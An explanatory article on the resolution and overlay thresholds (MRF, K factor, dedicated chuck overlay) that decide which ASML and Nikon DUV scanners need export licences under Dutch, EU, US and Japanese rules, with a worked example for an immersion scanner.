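# The technical thresholds that decide which ASML immersion and dry DUV scanners need an export licence

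## What do resolution and overlay mean in a chip-printing machine?

Chipmakers print most of the layers of a computer chip using deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography. A machine shines ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 248 or 193 nanometres (nm, millionths of a millimetre) through a plate that carries the circuit pattern, and projects a shrunken image of the pattern onto a silicon wafer. ASML, a Dutch company, and Nikon of Japan both make such machines. Dutch and American export rules sort them mainly by resolution, the size of the smallest feature a machine can print, and overlay, the error it makes in placing one printed pattern on an earlier one. If a machine prints finely and accurately enough, its exporter must apply for a licence. Engineers use both terms in more than one sense, and a machine's figures depend on which sense is used.

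### How a scanner builds a chip

A chip is a stack of patterned layers. Raaijmakers (2021), in the Dutch trade magazine Bits&Chips, gives a count of about sixty, while ASML's *How microchips are made* gives up to 100 for modern chips and up to four months for the whole process. The factory, or fab, repeats much the same steps for each layer. It deposits a film of material on the wafer and coats the film with photoresist, a chemical that changes where light strikes it. A lithography machine exposes the resist through a mask, the plate that carries that layer's pattern. A developer then washes away part of the resist, and etching cuts the remaining pattern into the film below.

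In this process, the lithography machine performs the exposure. Its lens shrinks the mask pattern to a quarter of its size. The *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Di*, an important machine in the export debate, has an exposure field of 26 by 33 millimetres, according to ASML's product page. The machine exposes each field gradually by moving the mask and wafer past the light, which is why engineers call it a scanner. It then steps to the next field and repeats the exposure until copies of the pattern cover the wafer.

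Much of the scanner's work is measurement. Earlier processing stresses the wafer and clamping it to a table bends it, so the pattern already on it is never exactly where it was designed to be. Before exposing the wafer, the scanner finds alignment marks on it and maps the height of its surface. Raaijmakers reports that ASML's NXT:2050i reads 55 such marks on each wafer while processing 295 wafers an hour.

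### The machine families

A fab needs its best machines only for some layers. In the most advanced plants, according to Raaijmakers, extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners print the first and finest layers, 193 nm immersion scanners print the next ones, and dry or older machines print the remaining, less critical layers. An immersion scanner has water between the lens and the wafer, where a dry scanner has air. Fabs still use dry machines because they are cheaper to buy and maintain, according to ASML's *DUV lithography systems*. The catalogue also includes even older "i-line" scanners, which use light of a longer wavelength than DUV.

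Typical figures for each family come from the 1980Di page, ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:870* and *TWINSCAN XT:1460K* pages for the two dry types, and ASML's *EUV lithography systems*. Numerical aperture (NA) measures the range of angles over which the lens gathers light.

| Family | Wavelength | Highest NA | Resolution ASML quotes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KrF dry (krypton fluoride laser) | 248 nm | 0.80 | 110 nm | NXT:870 |
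| ArF dry (argon fluoride laser) | 193 nm | 0.93 | 65 nm | XT:1460K |
| ArF immersion | 193 nm | 1.35 | 38 nm | NXT:1980Di |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 13 nm | NXE series |
| High-NA EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 8 nm | EXE series |

The two 193 nm families use the same kind of laser. The gap between 65 and 38 nm comes mostly from the water.

### Resolution

Chip patterns contain many rows of parallel lines, and engineers judge a scanner by how tightly it can pack them. The pitch is the distance from a point on one line to the same point on the next. Half of it is the half-pitch, which equals the width of one line when lines and spaces are equally wide. Mehrotra, Mack and Blaikie (2012), in *Super-resolution Imaging by Evanescent Wave Coupling to Surface States*, call pitch by far the most important dimension to shrink, because it determines how densely transistors fit on the chip. They define resolution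 as the smallest half-pitch, so a scanner with a resolution of 38 nm can print lines at a pitch as small as 76 nm.

The Rayleigh formula gives the resolution of a projection system:

resolution = k1 × wavelength / NA

Shorter wavelengths and larger apertures both make printable features smaller. The remaining term, k1, covers all the other factors. ASML's *Pushing k1 further* lists the angle and shape of the light that falls on the mask, as well as computed corrections to the mask pattern. ASML's DUV scanners can shape that light with an array of 4,000 small mirrors.

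k1 has a minimum value because of how a lens forms an image of fine lines. A mask with regular lines acts as a grating and splits the light into separate beams. One beam goes straight through, and the others leave at angles that widen as the pitch gets finer. For the first angled beam, the sine of the angle equals the wavelength divided by the pitch. The straight beam alone would light the wafer evenly. To print lines, the lens must catch at least one more beam and bring the two together on the resist, where they reinforce each other in some places and cancel in others.

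*Depth of Focus*, an extract from a field guide by the lithography specialist Chris Mack, works through the case where light falls squarely on the mask. At the finest printable pitch, the first angled beams just pass through the edge of the lens. That pitch equals the wavelength divided by NA, and the half-pitch is half as much, so k1 is 0.5. If the light is tilted, the straight beam can enter at one edge of the lens and the first angled beam at the opposite edge. This doubles the angular spread the lens can take in between them, which halves the smallest pitch and lowers k1 to 0.25. Because both beams are already at the edge, at any finer pitch the first angled beam misses the lens and the lines vanish, however good the resist or the mask.

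For an immersion scanner, 193 nm divided by 1.35 is 143 nm, and multiplying by the theoretical minimum k1 of 0.25 gives a resolution of 35.7 nm. Mack (2004), in *Got a Litho Question?*, put the practical limit at a k1 of about 0.28 for dipole illumination, which lights the mask from two opposite sides, because the two spots of light must have some width. ASML's 38 nm for the 1980Di corresponds to a k1 of 0.27, slightly better than Mack expected, but it applies only to lines running in one direction because dipole light can't print such fine lines in both. ASML quotes 40 nm for the same machine with a four-spot arrangement.

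The floor applies to dense lines printed in a single exposure. An isolated line has no hard cut-off, but its width gradually becomes harder to control as it gets narrower. Multi-patterning builds one layer from several exposures or process steps, so it can produce lines closer together than the formula allows for one exposure.

Chipmakers lowered k1 toward its floor slowly. *Optical lithography* (Lin, 2006), a review by a researcher at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, describes a k1 of 0.8 as comfortable and gives 0.4 for logic chips and 0.35 for memory chips as the practice of the time. Memory makers could go lower because they print one design in enormous numbers and can tune the whole process to it. Engineers calculate k1 from the feature size in the design and the machine's wavelength and NA, and a lower k1 means a harder job. *Litho World & Commerce* (Graphien, 2023), a primer by a pseudonymous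 industry veteran, points out that the export rules instead fix k1 and use the formula to calculate resolution.

### Why water helps

By the early 2000s the industry was struggling to improve either of the other terms, wavelength and aperture. The wavelength remained at 193 nm. According to *Extreme ultraviolet lithography reaches 5 nm resolution* (2024), developers tried 157 nm but gave up because calcium fluoride, the only practical lens material for that light, refracts it differently depending on its polarization. The aperture was also close to its limit.

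NA is the sine of the steepest angle at which light leaves the lens, multiplied by the refractive index of whatever lies between the lens and the wafer. A sine cannot exceed 1 and the refractive index of air is 1.0, so a dry scanner's NA cannot exceed 1. Lin called an NA of 0.93 already difficult and expensive, and calculated that raising it to 0.99 would improve resolution by only 6 per cent.

Water has a refractive index of about 1.44 for 193 nm light, so with the same sine of 0.93, NA rises to 1.34. *Immersion Lithography*, an extract published by the optics society SPIE, explains that water allows steeper rays to pass into the resist but does not itself make the angles larger. The manufacturer still has to build a lens that sends out those rays. ASML did so from 2003, and its *Lenses and mirrors* describes the resulting optical system as more than 1.2 metres tall and over a tonne in weight.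 At an equal k1, raising NA from 0.93 to 1.35 cuts the smallest half-pitch by 31 per cent.

Some accounts describe the same gain as water shortening the wavelength from 193 nm to about 134 nm. This is also correct, but an NA of 1.35 already includes the effect, so the wavelength to enter in the formula is 193 nm.

There is little room left to increase the numerical aperture. Mack predicted in 2004 that the practical maximum with water would be 1.3 to 1.35, and ASML's immersion scanners are at 1.35. Newer models therefore differ from older ones mainly in speed and overlay.

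### Overlay

Even a perfectly printed layer is useless if it is in the wrong place. Consider a contact, a small vertical plug of metal, that is 20 nm wide and should land exactly on a metal line of the same width. If the scanner places the contact 5 nm to one side, a quarter of it misses the line, and the resistance of the joint rises by a third if it is inversely proportional to the touching area. Bart Paarhuis of ASML told Raaijmakers that the consequences are lower speed and higher energy consumption. With 40 nm features, the same 5 nm error would raise the resistance by only 14 per cent, so smaller features need tighter tolerances.

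The same slip also narrows the gap between the contact and the neighbouring line from 20 nm to 15 nm. A contact that reaches that line causes a short circuit, and one that misses its own line altogether leaves the circuit open. Damage starts with smaller errors than these. SemiWiki, a trade site, summarised TSMC research from 2021 on how a misplaced contact makes the insulation between it and the next line break down more easily. The standard process in that work could not tolerate an error of 4 nm.

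Overlay is only one of the errors that use up the available space. Mack, Singh and Gstrein (2024), in *Modeling Edge Placement Error Performance of EUV and DSA Multipatterning Processes*, calculated how much of that space remains for overlay at very fine dimensions. In one example, the lines are 10 nm wide at a pitch of 18 nm, and the contacts measure 12 nm. With perfect placement, each contact clears the neighbouring line by 7 nm. Because line widths and edges vary at random, however, the average overlay error had to stay within a window 2.5 nm wide, or 1.25 nm to either side, to keep short circuits below one in ten billion. At a pitch of 21 nm, the window was nearly three times as wide, at 6.9 nm. The same geometry applies at every scale, though these EUV-based patterns are finer than anything a DUV scanner prints in one exposure.

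A rule of thumb sets the overlay tolerance at about a third of the smallest feature's size. Lin used it in 2006, and Semiconductor Engineering's *How Overlay Keeps Pace With EUV Patterning* still gives 30 per cent. For a 38 nm feature, the tolerance is 11 to 13 nm, far looser than the 1.50 and 2.40 nm in the export rules. Differences of a nanometre begin to matter when chipmakers print features too small for a single exposure. They then print one layer in several passes through the scanner, and each pass has to align accurately with the others.

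### Three ways to state overlay

Dedicated chuck overlay (DCO) measures how accurately a machine aligns a new layer with one it printed earlier. These scanners have two chucks, the tables that hold the wafers, and in the test each wafer returns to the same one. In the ASML procedure Raaijmakers describes, the scanner prints a grid of 49 marks in an exposure field, prints a second set as the next layer, and compares the positions of the two sets with its own alignment sensor. ASML typically ran twelve wafers in three lots. The best results for the NXT:2050i were 0.7 to 0.8 nm, against a specification of 1 nm. A published DCO is thus a guaranteed limit under test conditions, and an individual machine may do better.

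Matched-machine overlay (MMO) applies when different scanners print the two layers. It is larger than DCO because each scanner's lens distorts the image slightly differently and each machine positions wafers on a slightly different grid. Fabs accept the larger error so that a wafer can go to whichever scanner in a matched group is free and one breakdown does not hold up the line. Graphien writes that matching nearly doubles the error, but ASML's specifications suggest an increase of about half. The 1980Di has a DCO of 1.6 nm and an MMO of 2.5 nm, and ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2100i* page lists 0.9 and 1.3 nm for that newer model.

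On-product overlay is the overlay a fab measures on the wafers it intends to sell. Unlike clean, flat test wafers, these have gone through weeks of heating, coating and etching. *On-product overlay improvement with an enhanced alignment system* (Shibazaki, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2017), a paper on Nikon's scanner development, includes errors from the product wafer and the machine's long-term stability in this figure. Fabs measure it with separate instruments, usually on small targets in the strips between chips, once after developing the resist and often again after etching. ASML's Jan Mulkens told Semiconductor Engineering that leading customers were achieving 2 to 2.5 nm.

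Overlay error can be much larger on product wafers than in tests. The NXT:2050i has a DCO of 1 nm, and in ASML's best tests it aligned to within 1.2 nm of a layer printed by an EUV scanner. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2050i* page lists 2.5 nm for the same pairing on product wafers. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1470* page lists an overlay better than 4.5 nm for that dry scanner, but this is also an on-product figure and isn't directly comparable to a DCO threshold.

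The 1.50 and 2.40 nm in the export rules refer to DCO. This measure is useful to a regulator because the manufacturer can state it for each model before any sale. However, it describes the machine, and the chipmaker also has some influence over the overlay achieved on the wafer. According to Graphien, a fab can send a wafer back to the same scanner for its critical layers, measure more alignment marks, or strip the resist and print again if the first attempt is poorly aligned. Each of these methods reduces output or requires more machines, so fabs use them sparingly when they have a choice.

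### What a node name tells

News reports usually describe chips by node, as in "7 nm" or "14 nm". A node is a generation of manufacturing technology, and its name no longer matches any measurement on the chip. Cadence, a supplier of chip-design software, says that nothing on a 7 nm process is 7 nm. It gives the smallest pitch as about 80 nm for the 20 and 22 nm nodes and about 48 nm for the 7 and 10 nm nodes, with small differences between companies. Node names also differ between companies. Intel's 10 nm was roughly what contract manufacturers sold as 7 nm. The mismatch between name and size goes back to at least 2006, when Lin described a "45-nm node" whose half-pitch was 65 nm.

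A scanner's resolution should therefore be compared with a chip's half-pitch, not its node name. A resolution of 38 nm does not mean that a scanner is for making "38 nm chips", and a 45 nm limit in an export rule does not refer to the 45 nm node. A chip with a pitch of 48 nm has a half-pitch of 24 nm, which no immersion scanner can print in one exposure. Whether a fab can make such a chip with immersion machines depends on how well it can combine exposures, which depends partly on overlay.

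### A licence requirement is not a ban

The export rules require a licence for machines beyond the thresholds. The exporter has to apply before shipping, and the government may approve the application, refuse it, or approve it with conditions. Unlike a ban, a licence requirement leaves the decision to officials, who can treat two customers differently or become stricter without changing the regulation.

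In practice, a licence requirement can come close to a ban. Graphien describes the American licence rules of October 2023 as "effectively barring" sales to Chinese companies, and the same article calls the Dutch licensing rules of that year a ban. Calling such rules a ban is close to accurate if a government refuses nearly every application. It is misleading if the government approves some sales, or if a machine falls below the threshold and the exporter needs no licence on that ground. The thresholds show only which sales come up for review, so finding out which sales a government has stopped requires its record of approvals and refusals.

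## What exactly do the Dutch, European, American and Japanese rules say?

A Dutch exporter needs a licence to ship a DUV scanner out of the European Union if the machine's minimum resolvable feature size (MRF), the legal measure of resolution, is 45 nm or less and its DCO is 2.40 nm or less. Of these scanners, those with a DCO of 1.50 nm or less are on the EU's list of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, and those above 1.50 nm are on a Dutch national list. American rules use the same numbers but leave most licensing of Dutch and Japanese machines to those countries' governments.

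Governments introduced these rules between July 2023 and November 2025 and renumbered the items during that time. In a code such as 3B801.f.6, the 3 stands for electronics and the B for production and test equipment. A D in place of the B stands for software, and an E stands for technology, meaning the know-how needed to develop, make or use a product. The digits after the letter identify the list, so 3B501 is European and 3B801 is Dutch. However, 3B001 appears on both the EU and American lists and covers different items on each.

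| In force from | Issued by | Code at that date | Machines covered | Destinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 July 2023 | Japan | – | Argon fluoride immersion equipment | All |
| 1 September 2023 | Netherlands | 3B001.f.4 | MRF ≤ 45 nm and DCO ≤ 1.50 nm | Outside the EU |
| 17 November 2023 | United States | 3B001.f.1.b.2.a | MRF ≤ 45 nm and DCO ≤ 1.50 nm | Macau and arms-embargoed countries, including China |
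| 17 November 2023 | United States | 3B001.f.1.b.2.b | MRF ≤ 45 nm and DCO > 1.50 to 2.4 nm | As above |
| 7 September 2024 | Netherlands | 3B801.f.5 (formerly 3B001.f.4) | MRF ≤ 45 nm and DCO ≤ 1.50 nm | Outside the EU |
| 7 September 2024 | Netherlands | 3B801.f.6 | MRF ≤ 45 nm and DCO > 1.50 to 2.40 nm | Outside the EU |
| 1 April 2025 | Netherlands | 3B801.f.7, 3B802.c.2, 3D809 | Speed upgrades, overlay metrology, computational lithography software | Outside the EU |
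| 15 November 2025 | European Union | 3B501.f.1.b (formerly 3B801.f.5) | MRF ≤ 45 nm and DCO ≤ 1.50 nm | Outside the EU |

### The first Dutch regulation

The Netherlands introduced its licence requirement through the *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders*, a regulation on advanced chip-making equipment. The Dutch government gazette, the Staatscourant, published it on 30 June 2023, and it took effect on 1 September. The Dutch minister for foreign trade used a power in EU law that lets member states, for reasons of public security or human rights, require licences for goods that are not on the common European list.

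Item 3B001.f.4 applied to machines that step or scan a pattern across a wafer using light or X-rays. With a light source of 193 nm or longer, a machine fell under the item only if it met both of these conditions:

- an MRF of 45 nm or less, calculated with the Rayleigh formula from the machine's highest numerical aperture and a fixed K factor of 0.25
- a maximum DCO of 1.50 nm or less

An immersion scanner with a DCO of 1.6 nm therefore needed no licence under this item, and neither did a dry scanner with excellent overlay but too coarse a resolution. Both limits are inclusive, so a DCO of exactly 1.50 nm meets the DCO criterion. The item also covered any machine with a wavelength shorter than 193 nm, but the 2024 version dropped that part.

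The regulation defines export as taking goods out of the EU's customs territory and names no country, so a sale to Taiwan or the United States requires a licence just as a sale to China does. The exporter applies to Dutch Customs and gives the destination, the recipient and the end user. Customs may also ask for the sales contract and a declaration of how the buyer will use the machine. The government can withdraw a licence if the exporter supplied wrong information or broke the licence conditions, or for reasons of foreign or security policy. The ministry expected 24 applications at the start and 20 a year after that, for everything the regulation covered.

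### The American band and the zero threshold

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, listed the same machines and a further group in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). The bureau published the rule on 25 October 2023, and it took effect on 17 November. Paragraph 3B001.f.1.b.2.a matches the Dutch item for DUV machines. Paragraph 3B001.f.1.b.2.b adds scanners with the same resolution and a DCO above 1.50 nm, up to and including 2.4 nm.

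The American definition of DCO is almost word for word the Dutch one, and neither includes a test procedure. Other entries on the American list are stricter about measurement. The entry for mask-making equipment, for example, gives its overlay limit as "mean + 3 sigma", the average error plus three standard deviations, which covers nearly all measurements. Scanners have no such formula, so their classification depends in practice on the figure in the manufacturer's specification.

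Unlike the Dutch regulation, the American rule applies only to certain destinations: Macau and the countries in Country Group D:5, which are under a US arms embargo. China, Russia, Belarus and Venezuela are among them. The bureau also set out how it would decide applications:

- It presumes denial where the buyer will make advanced chips.
- It presumes approval for factories whose owners have their headquarters in the United States or an allied country, and where a foreign machine outside American control could do the same job.
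- It decides case by case where the listing of the machine is the only reason for needing a licence, as when a factory makes only older chips.

The Dutch regulation has no comparable presumptions.

ASML builds its scanners in the Netherlands, so the United States needs a legal basis to control their export. One basis is that US export law applies to a foreign-made product if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value, normally 25 per cent for goods going to China. Below that share, called the de minimis level, the product is outside American jurisdiction on that basis. For example, a $60 million scanner containing $6 million of controlled American parts, or 10 per cent of its value, would ordinarily need no American licence.

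For scanners in the band from 1.50 to 2.4 nm, the Bureau of Industry and Security set the level at zero, so a single controlled American part was enough to bring the machine under American law. The zero level applied only to machines destined for developing or producing advanced logic chips, meaning chips at the 16/14 nm node or below, or chips with non-planar transistors, which rise above the surface of the silicon. It also did not apply if the country that first exported the machine had put it on its own control list. The bureau said it saw no need for additional American controls where another country had equivalent ones.

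The zero level covers only the upper band because of the exception. The Netherlands already required licences for scanners at or below 1.50 nm, so the exception would have removed those machines from an American zero rule. In 2023 the Netherlands did not control scanners between 1.50 and 2.4 nm. The American rule filled that gap, and the Dutch government could take the decisions back by listing the machines itself.

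### Japan's entry

Japan is the only country the American rule names as having its own control. According to a footnote to the exception, Japan added "ArF-wet lithography equipment", meaning 193 nm immersion scanners, to its control list for all regions on 23 July 2023. The Dutch control, which also applied to all destinations, took effect about six weeks later.

The footnote describes the equipment by type and gives no resolution or overlay figure, so it does not show whether Japan draws a line at 1.50 nm, at 2.40 nm or at neither. But the bureau attached it to a provision that deals only with the band from 1.50 to 2.4 nm, which suggests American officials regarded Japan's entry as covering that band. This matters for Nikon, the other maker of immersion scanners. If Japan's entry had stopped at 1.50 nm, a Nikon machine with a DCO of 2 nm and some American parts would have needed an American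 licence to go to an advanced logic factory in China. If the entry has no overlay test, or one at 2.40 nm or higher, the Japanese government decides whether to allow the export.

### The Dutch take over the band

The Netherlands listed the band in the Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024), an amendment published on 6 September 2024 that took effect the next day. It created item 3B801.f.6, which has the same wavelength and MRF wording as the older item but covers a DCO above 1.50 nm and up to 2.40 nm. It also changed the older item's code to 3B801.f.5, because in September 2023 the EU had begun to use some of the same codes for other products. Existing licences remained valid.

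Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government retakes export control over ASML's fab tools* reported ASML's announcement that it would apply to the Dutch government instead of the American one for export licences for two older immersion models. The company cited the American exception as the legal basis, called the change technical and expected no effect on its finances.

The change moved licensing of these machines from Washington to The Hague and widened the range of sales that need a licence. The American zero level applied only to machines going to a country on the American list for use in making advanced logic chips. The Dutch item has neither condition. A scanner with a DCO of 1.6 nm that ASML sells to a Chinese factory making 40 nm chips, or to a memory maker in South Korea, has needed a Dutch licence since September 2024. Officials can readily approve such sales, but they see every one. Even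 so, the ministry expected the extension to lead to only nine applications at first and five a year afterwards.

### What the United States changed in December 2024

American law can also cover a foreign product because of how it was made. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) applied this to chip-making equipment, including scanners under 3B001.f.1. The rule took effect on 2 December 2024, and exporters had until 31 December to comply with its equipment provisions.

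A foreign-made scanner bound for Macau or a D:5 country comes under this rule if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, comes from a plant whose major equipment is such a product, or contains a component from such a plant. The component can be an ordinary computer chip. In a companion rule for named companies, the bureau presumed that at least one American tool is used in making any chip. On that reasoning, practically every modern scanner is covered, because they all contain chips.

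On its own, this would have brought every ASML and Nikon sale to China back under American jurisdiction. The bureau prevented that with two exemptions from the licence requirement. One covers exporters in countries on a special list, which includes the Netherlands and Japan, and the other covers exporters in any country with equivalent controls. A company cannot use either exemption if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country.

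The December rule therefore changed little for new machines leaving the Netherlands or Japan, but it matters more for used machines. A chipmaker in a country with neither exemption now needs an American licence to sell a scanner with a DCO of 1.4 nm to a Chinese buyer, even if ASML built the machine in the Netherlands and exported it years ago. A Chinese-owned dealer with an office in the Netherlands could not use the exemption either.

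The companion rule covers shipments to certain companies on the Entity List, the American list of restricted foreign firms. It applies to a wider range of equipment, including less advanced machines, but generally exempts the same allied countries.

The December rule also revised eight existing codes and created eight more, including 3B993 for further chip-making equipment. The October 2023 codes are therefore no longer a reliable guide to how the American list classifies a given scanner. A month after the December rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) amended and clarified it in a rule mainly about computing chips.

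### The lower range moves to the European list

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* brought the stricter scanner item into EU law. The European Commission adopted it on 8 September 2025 and published it on 14 November, and it took effect the next day. The EU list normally follows unanimous decisions by members of international export-control groups such as the Wassenaar Arrangement. According to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*, this update also included items that had failed to win unanimous support there but that EU member states backed.

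The Netherlands then shortened its own list through the Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025). The gazette published it on 24 November with retroactive effect from 15 November. Its conversion table changes 3B801.f.5, the item for scanners at or below 1.50 nm, to the European code 3B501.f.1.b. According to the explanatory note, the EU regulation does not change which products are controlled. Customs replaced the existing licences itself, so companies did not have to apply again.

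The move extended the requirement to exporters throughout the EU. It made little difference to ASML, which still applies to the Dutch authorities for licences. Item 3B801.f.6, which covers the band from 1.50 to 2.40 nm, stayed on the Dutch list. Two otherwise similar immersion scanners can therefore fall under different laws if their DCOs differ by a few tenths of a nanometre. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* generally advises checking both EU and national requirements, and that advice applies directly to these machines.

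Lester (July 2026) reported in *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* that the EU had collected the lists of Spain, the Netherlands and Finland. The Dutch list still included lithography equipment. Because the list appears in the EU compilation, other member states can require licences for the same goods, which makes it harder to avoid the Dutch control by exporting through a neighbouring country.

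The EU updated its list again on 20 November 2026. The summary in *Check your material master*, a guide from the export-compliance software vendor AEB, mentions additions to 3B501 for EUV lithography, EUV masks, metal deposition and wafer cleaning. It also mentions changes to some control parameters but doesn't link any of them to DUV scanners.

### Clauses that guard the thresholds

From the start, the Dutch regulation also covered specially designed components and accessories, software for developing, producing or using the listed scanners (3D007), and the technology necessary for the same purposes (3E005). Without these controls, a chipmaker could get around the limits on complete machines by importing the parts and know-how to build or improve one. The 2024 amendment split these items to match the two overlay ranges. Software and technology for scanners with an overlay at or below 1.50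 nm became 3D805 and 3E805, and moved to the EU list with the machines in November 2025. The equivalents for the upper range, 3D806 and 3E806, remain Dutch controls.

The Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025) added three more specific clauses. The gazette published it on 15 January 2025, and it took effect on 1 April. All three clauses were still on the Dutch national list after the reorganisation that November.

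Item 3B801.f.7 covers equipment designed or modified to raise the number of wafers a listed scanner processes per hour by at least 1 per cent, over any time interval. For a scanner that processes 295 wafers an hour, that means about three more. Because the item covers the added equipment rather than the scanner, it also applies to upgrades for machines that reached China before any licence requirement existed.

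Speed matters because multi-patterning and extra alignment measurements reduce output, and a faster scanner recovers some of it. The clause applies only to upgrades for scanners within the listed resolution and overlay ranges, so it doesn't cover equipment that speeds up a machine with a DCO of 2.5 nm. It also doesn't mention upgrades that improve overlay. The general wording on specially designed components and accessories may cover these upgrades for a listed scanner, but their status is less clear for an unlisted one.

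The United States closed a related gap in its December 2024 rule. Manufacturers sometimes ship hardware or software with functions that work only after the customer enters a software key. The Bureau of Industry and Security specified that a key that unlocks software is subject to the same controls as that software, and a key that unlocks hardware is subject to the same controls as the corresponding software.

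Item 3D809 covers **computational lithography software**, which uses computer models to predict and improve how a pattern will print. Such programs calculate the mask corrections that help a chipmaker work at a lower k1. The item applies only to software for developing or producing patterns on DUV masks. It has no MRF or DCO test, so as worded it also covers software for masks that only a dry scanner will use, even though the scanner itself needs no licence under the lithography items.

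**Overlay metrology.** Item 3B802.c.2 covers separate instruments that measure overlay or focus on production wafers, using either images of the marks or the way the marks diffract light. An instrument is covered only if its overlay measurements are accurate to 0.5 nm or better and it has at least one of two features: a design for integration into a track (the machine that coats wafers with resist and develops them), or fast wavelength switching, which means changing the colour of the measuring light and taking a reading within 25 milliseconds.

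The 0.5 nm is the accuracy of the measuring instrument, not a third overlay limit for scanners. A fab uses these measurements to correct the scanner's settings for later wafers, and it cannot reliably correct an error smaller than its instruments can detect. 0.5 nm is about a fifth to a quarter of the on-product overlay that leading chipmakers achieve. This item does not cover a stand-alone instrument without fast wavelength switching, however accurate it is.

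### One machine through the tests

To see the order in which the tests apply, suppose ASML wants to ship an immersion scanner from the Netherlands to a Chinese factory that makes 14 nm logic chips. The scanner has a wavelength of 193 nm, an NA of 1.35 and a DCO of 1.6 nm, the figures ASML publishes for the 1980Di.

1. **Wavelength.** The DUV items start at 193 nm, and the limit includes that number. A shorter wavelength would lead to the separate rules for EUV.
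2. **MRF.** The formula gives 35.7 nm, which is below 45 nm. The machine meets the resolution test.
3. **DCO.** At 1.6 nm, the machine misses the European item, which ends at 1.50 nm. It falls within the Dutch band and has the code 3B801.f.6.
4. **Destination.** China is outside the EU's customs territory, so ASML needs a licence. Delivery to a factory in Germany would not count as an export.
5. **Licensing authority.** ASML applies to the Dutch government through Customs. The American zero de minimis level does not apply, because the Netherlands has the machine on its own list. The December 2024 rule does not require an American licence either, because the exporter is a Dutch company shipping from the Netherlands.

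With a DCO of 1.4 nm, only the third step would change. The code would be 3B501.f.1.b and the legal basis would be EU law, but the application would still go to the Dutch authorities.

With a DCO of 2.5 nm, the machine would fall outside both scanner items, so ASML would need no licence under them. But if American law applies to the machine for another reason, such as a large enough share of American parts, the exporter needs an American licence whenever it knows that the buyer will use the machine to make advanced chips in China. That requirement depends on the chips the factory makes, not on the scanner's overlay figure.

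## How does the resolution test separate immersion from dry scanners?

Under the resolution test in the export rules, a scanner using 193 nm light meets the 45 nm criterion only if its lens has a numerical aperture of about 1.07 or higher. No lens working in air can reach that figure, and current immersion scanners are well above it. This separation depends on the K factor of 0.25 in the legal formula. An older version of the test had the same 45 nm limit but a K factor of 0.35, and it covered no immersion scanners.

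### The calculation

For a 193 nm scanner, the numerator in the legal formula is 193 times 0.25, or 48.25 nm. Dividing that by an immersion scanner's maximum NA of 1.35 gives an MRF of 35.7 nm, which is within the limit, while dividing by a dry scanner's 0.93 gives 51.9 nm, which is outside it. A 248 nm scanner with the same NA as the dry scanner has an MRF of 66.7 nm.

With the MRF limit set at 45 nm, a 193 nm scanner needs an NA of about 1.07 (48.25 divided by 45) to meet the test. The NA of a dry scanner cannot exceed 1, so its MRF at 193 nm cannot fall below 48.25 nm, however good the lens. At 248 nm the required NA is 1.38, slightly more than the best immersion lenses have.

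The formula has no term for water, so an immersion scanner with an NA of only 1.0 would have the same 48.25 nm MRF as the perfect dry lens and need no licence under these items. Multi-patterning does not change the MRF either. A dry scanner's MRF is still 51.9 nm if a fab combines several exposures on it to make lines finer than 45 nm.

The formula specifies the maximum NA, which matters because operators can adjust the aperture. The NA of ASML's dry NXT:1470, for example, ranges from 0.70 to 0.93, which would give an MRF anywhere from 68.9 to 51.9 nm. The older European formula divides by "numerical aperture" without specifying a setting, so an exporter might have argued for a lower one.

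### Why a K of 0.35 covered no immersion scanner

With a K of 0.35, the same immersion scanner has a calculated resolution of 50.0 nm and falls outside the limit. It would need an NA of 1.50 to reach 45 nm, but water's refractive index limits NA to about 1.44, which gives 46.9 nm.

The older 45 nm criterion could not apply to any 193 nm scanner using air or water, however good its optics. The entry covered EUV machines through a separate criterion for wavelengths shorter than 193 nm.

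The table compares both legal scores with the resolution ASML quotes for each family. The last column shows the k1 an engineer would calculate from ASML's figure.

| Scanner | Maximum NA | MRF at K = 0.25 | MRF at K = 0.35 | Resolution ASML quotes | k1 implied by ASML's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 193 nm immersion | 1.35 | 35.7 nm | 50.0 nm | 38 nm | 0.27 |
| 193 nm dry | 0.93 | 51.9 nm | 72.6 nm | 65 nm | 0.31 |
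| 248 nm dry | 0.80 | 77.5 nm | 108.5 nm | 110 nm | 0.35 |

### When the lists changed

The European Union was using a K of 0.35 by January 2022. The European Commission's *Corrigendum to Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/1* (2022) replaced the lithography entry, 3B001.f, with text that set an MRF of 45 nm and a K of 0.35 but no overlay limit for scanners. The older American entry was almost identical. Westcon-Comstor's *Annex a ECCN categories*, a technology distributor's undated copy of the American list, gives the same two values under 3B001.f.1.b.

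AEB explains that members of the Wassenaar Arrangement copy its decisions into their own lists. The shared wording therefore suggests a common origin in the Arrangement, so the value 0.35 very probably came from there.

Graphien instead attributes the wrong K factor to the US Commerce Department's rules of 7 October 2022. The European corrigendum predates those rules by more than eight months, so the value cannot have originated in them. The rules did create a new equipment entry, 3B090, but the parts of it that the Bureau of Industry and Security moved to other codes a year later all concern machines that deposit films, not scanners.

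The Netherlands changed the K factor first, using 0.25 in a June 2023 regulation that took effect on 1 September. The United States followed on 17 November 2023, replacing 0.35 with 0.25 in its existing entry. The bureau described the new overlay limits and the definition of DCO when it explained the revision, but did not mention the K factor. Yet without the lower K, the overlay limits would have had no effect, because no immersion scanner would have met the resolution criterion.

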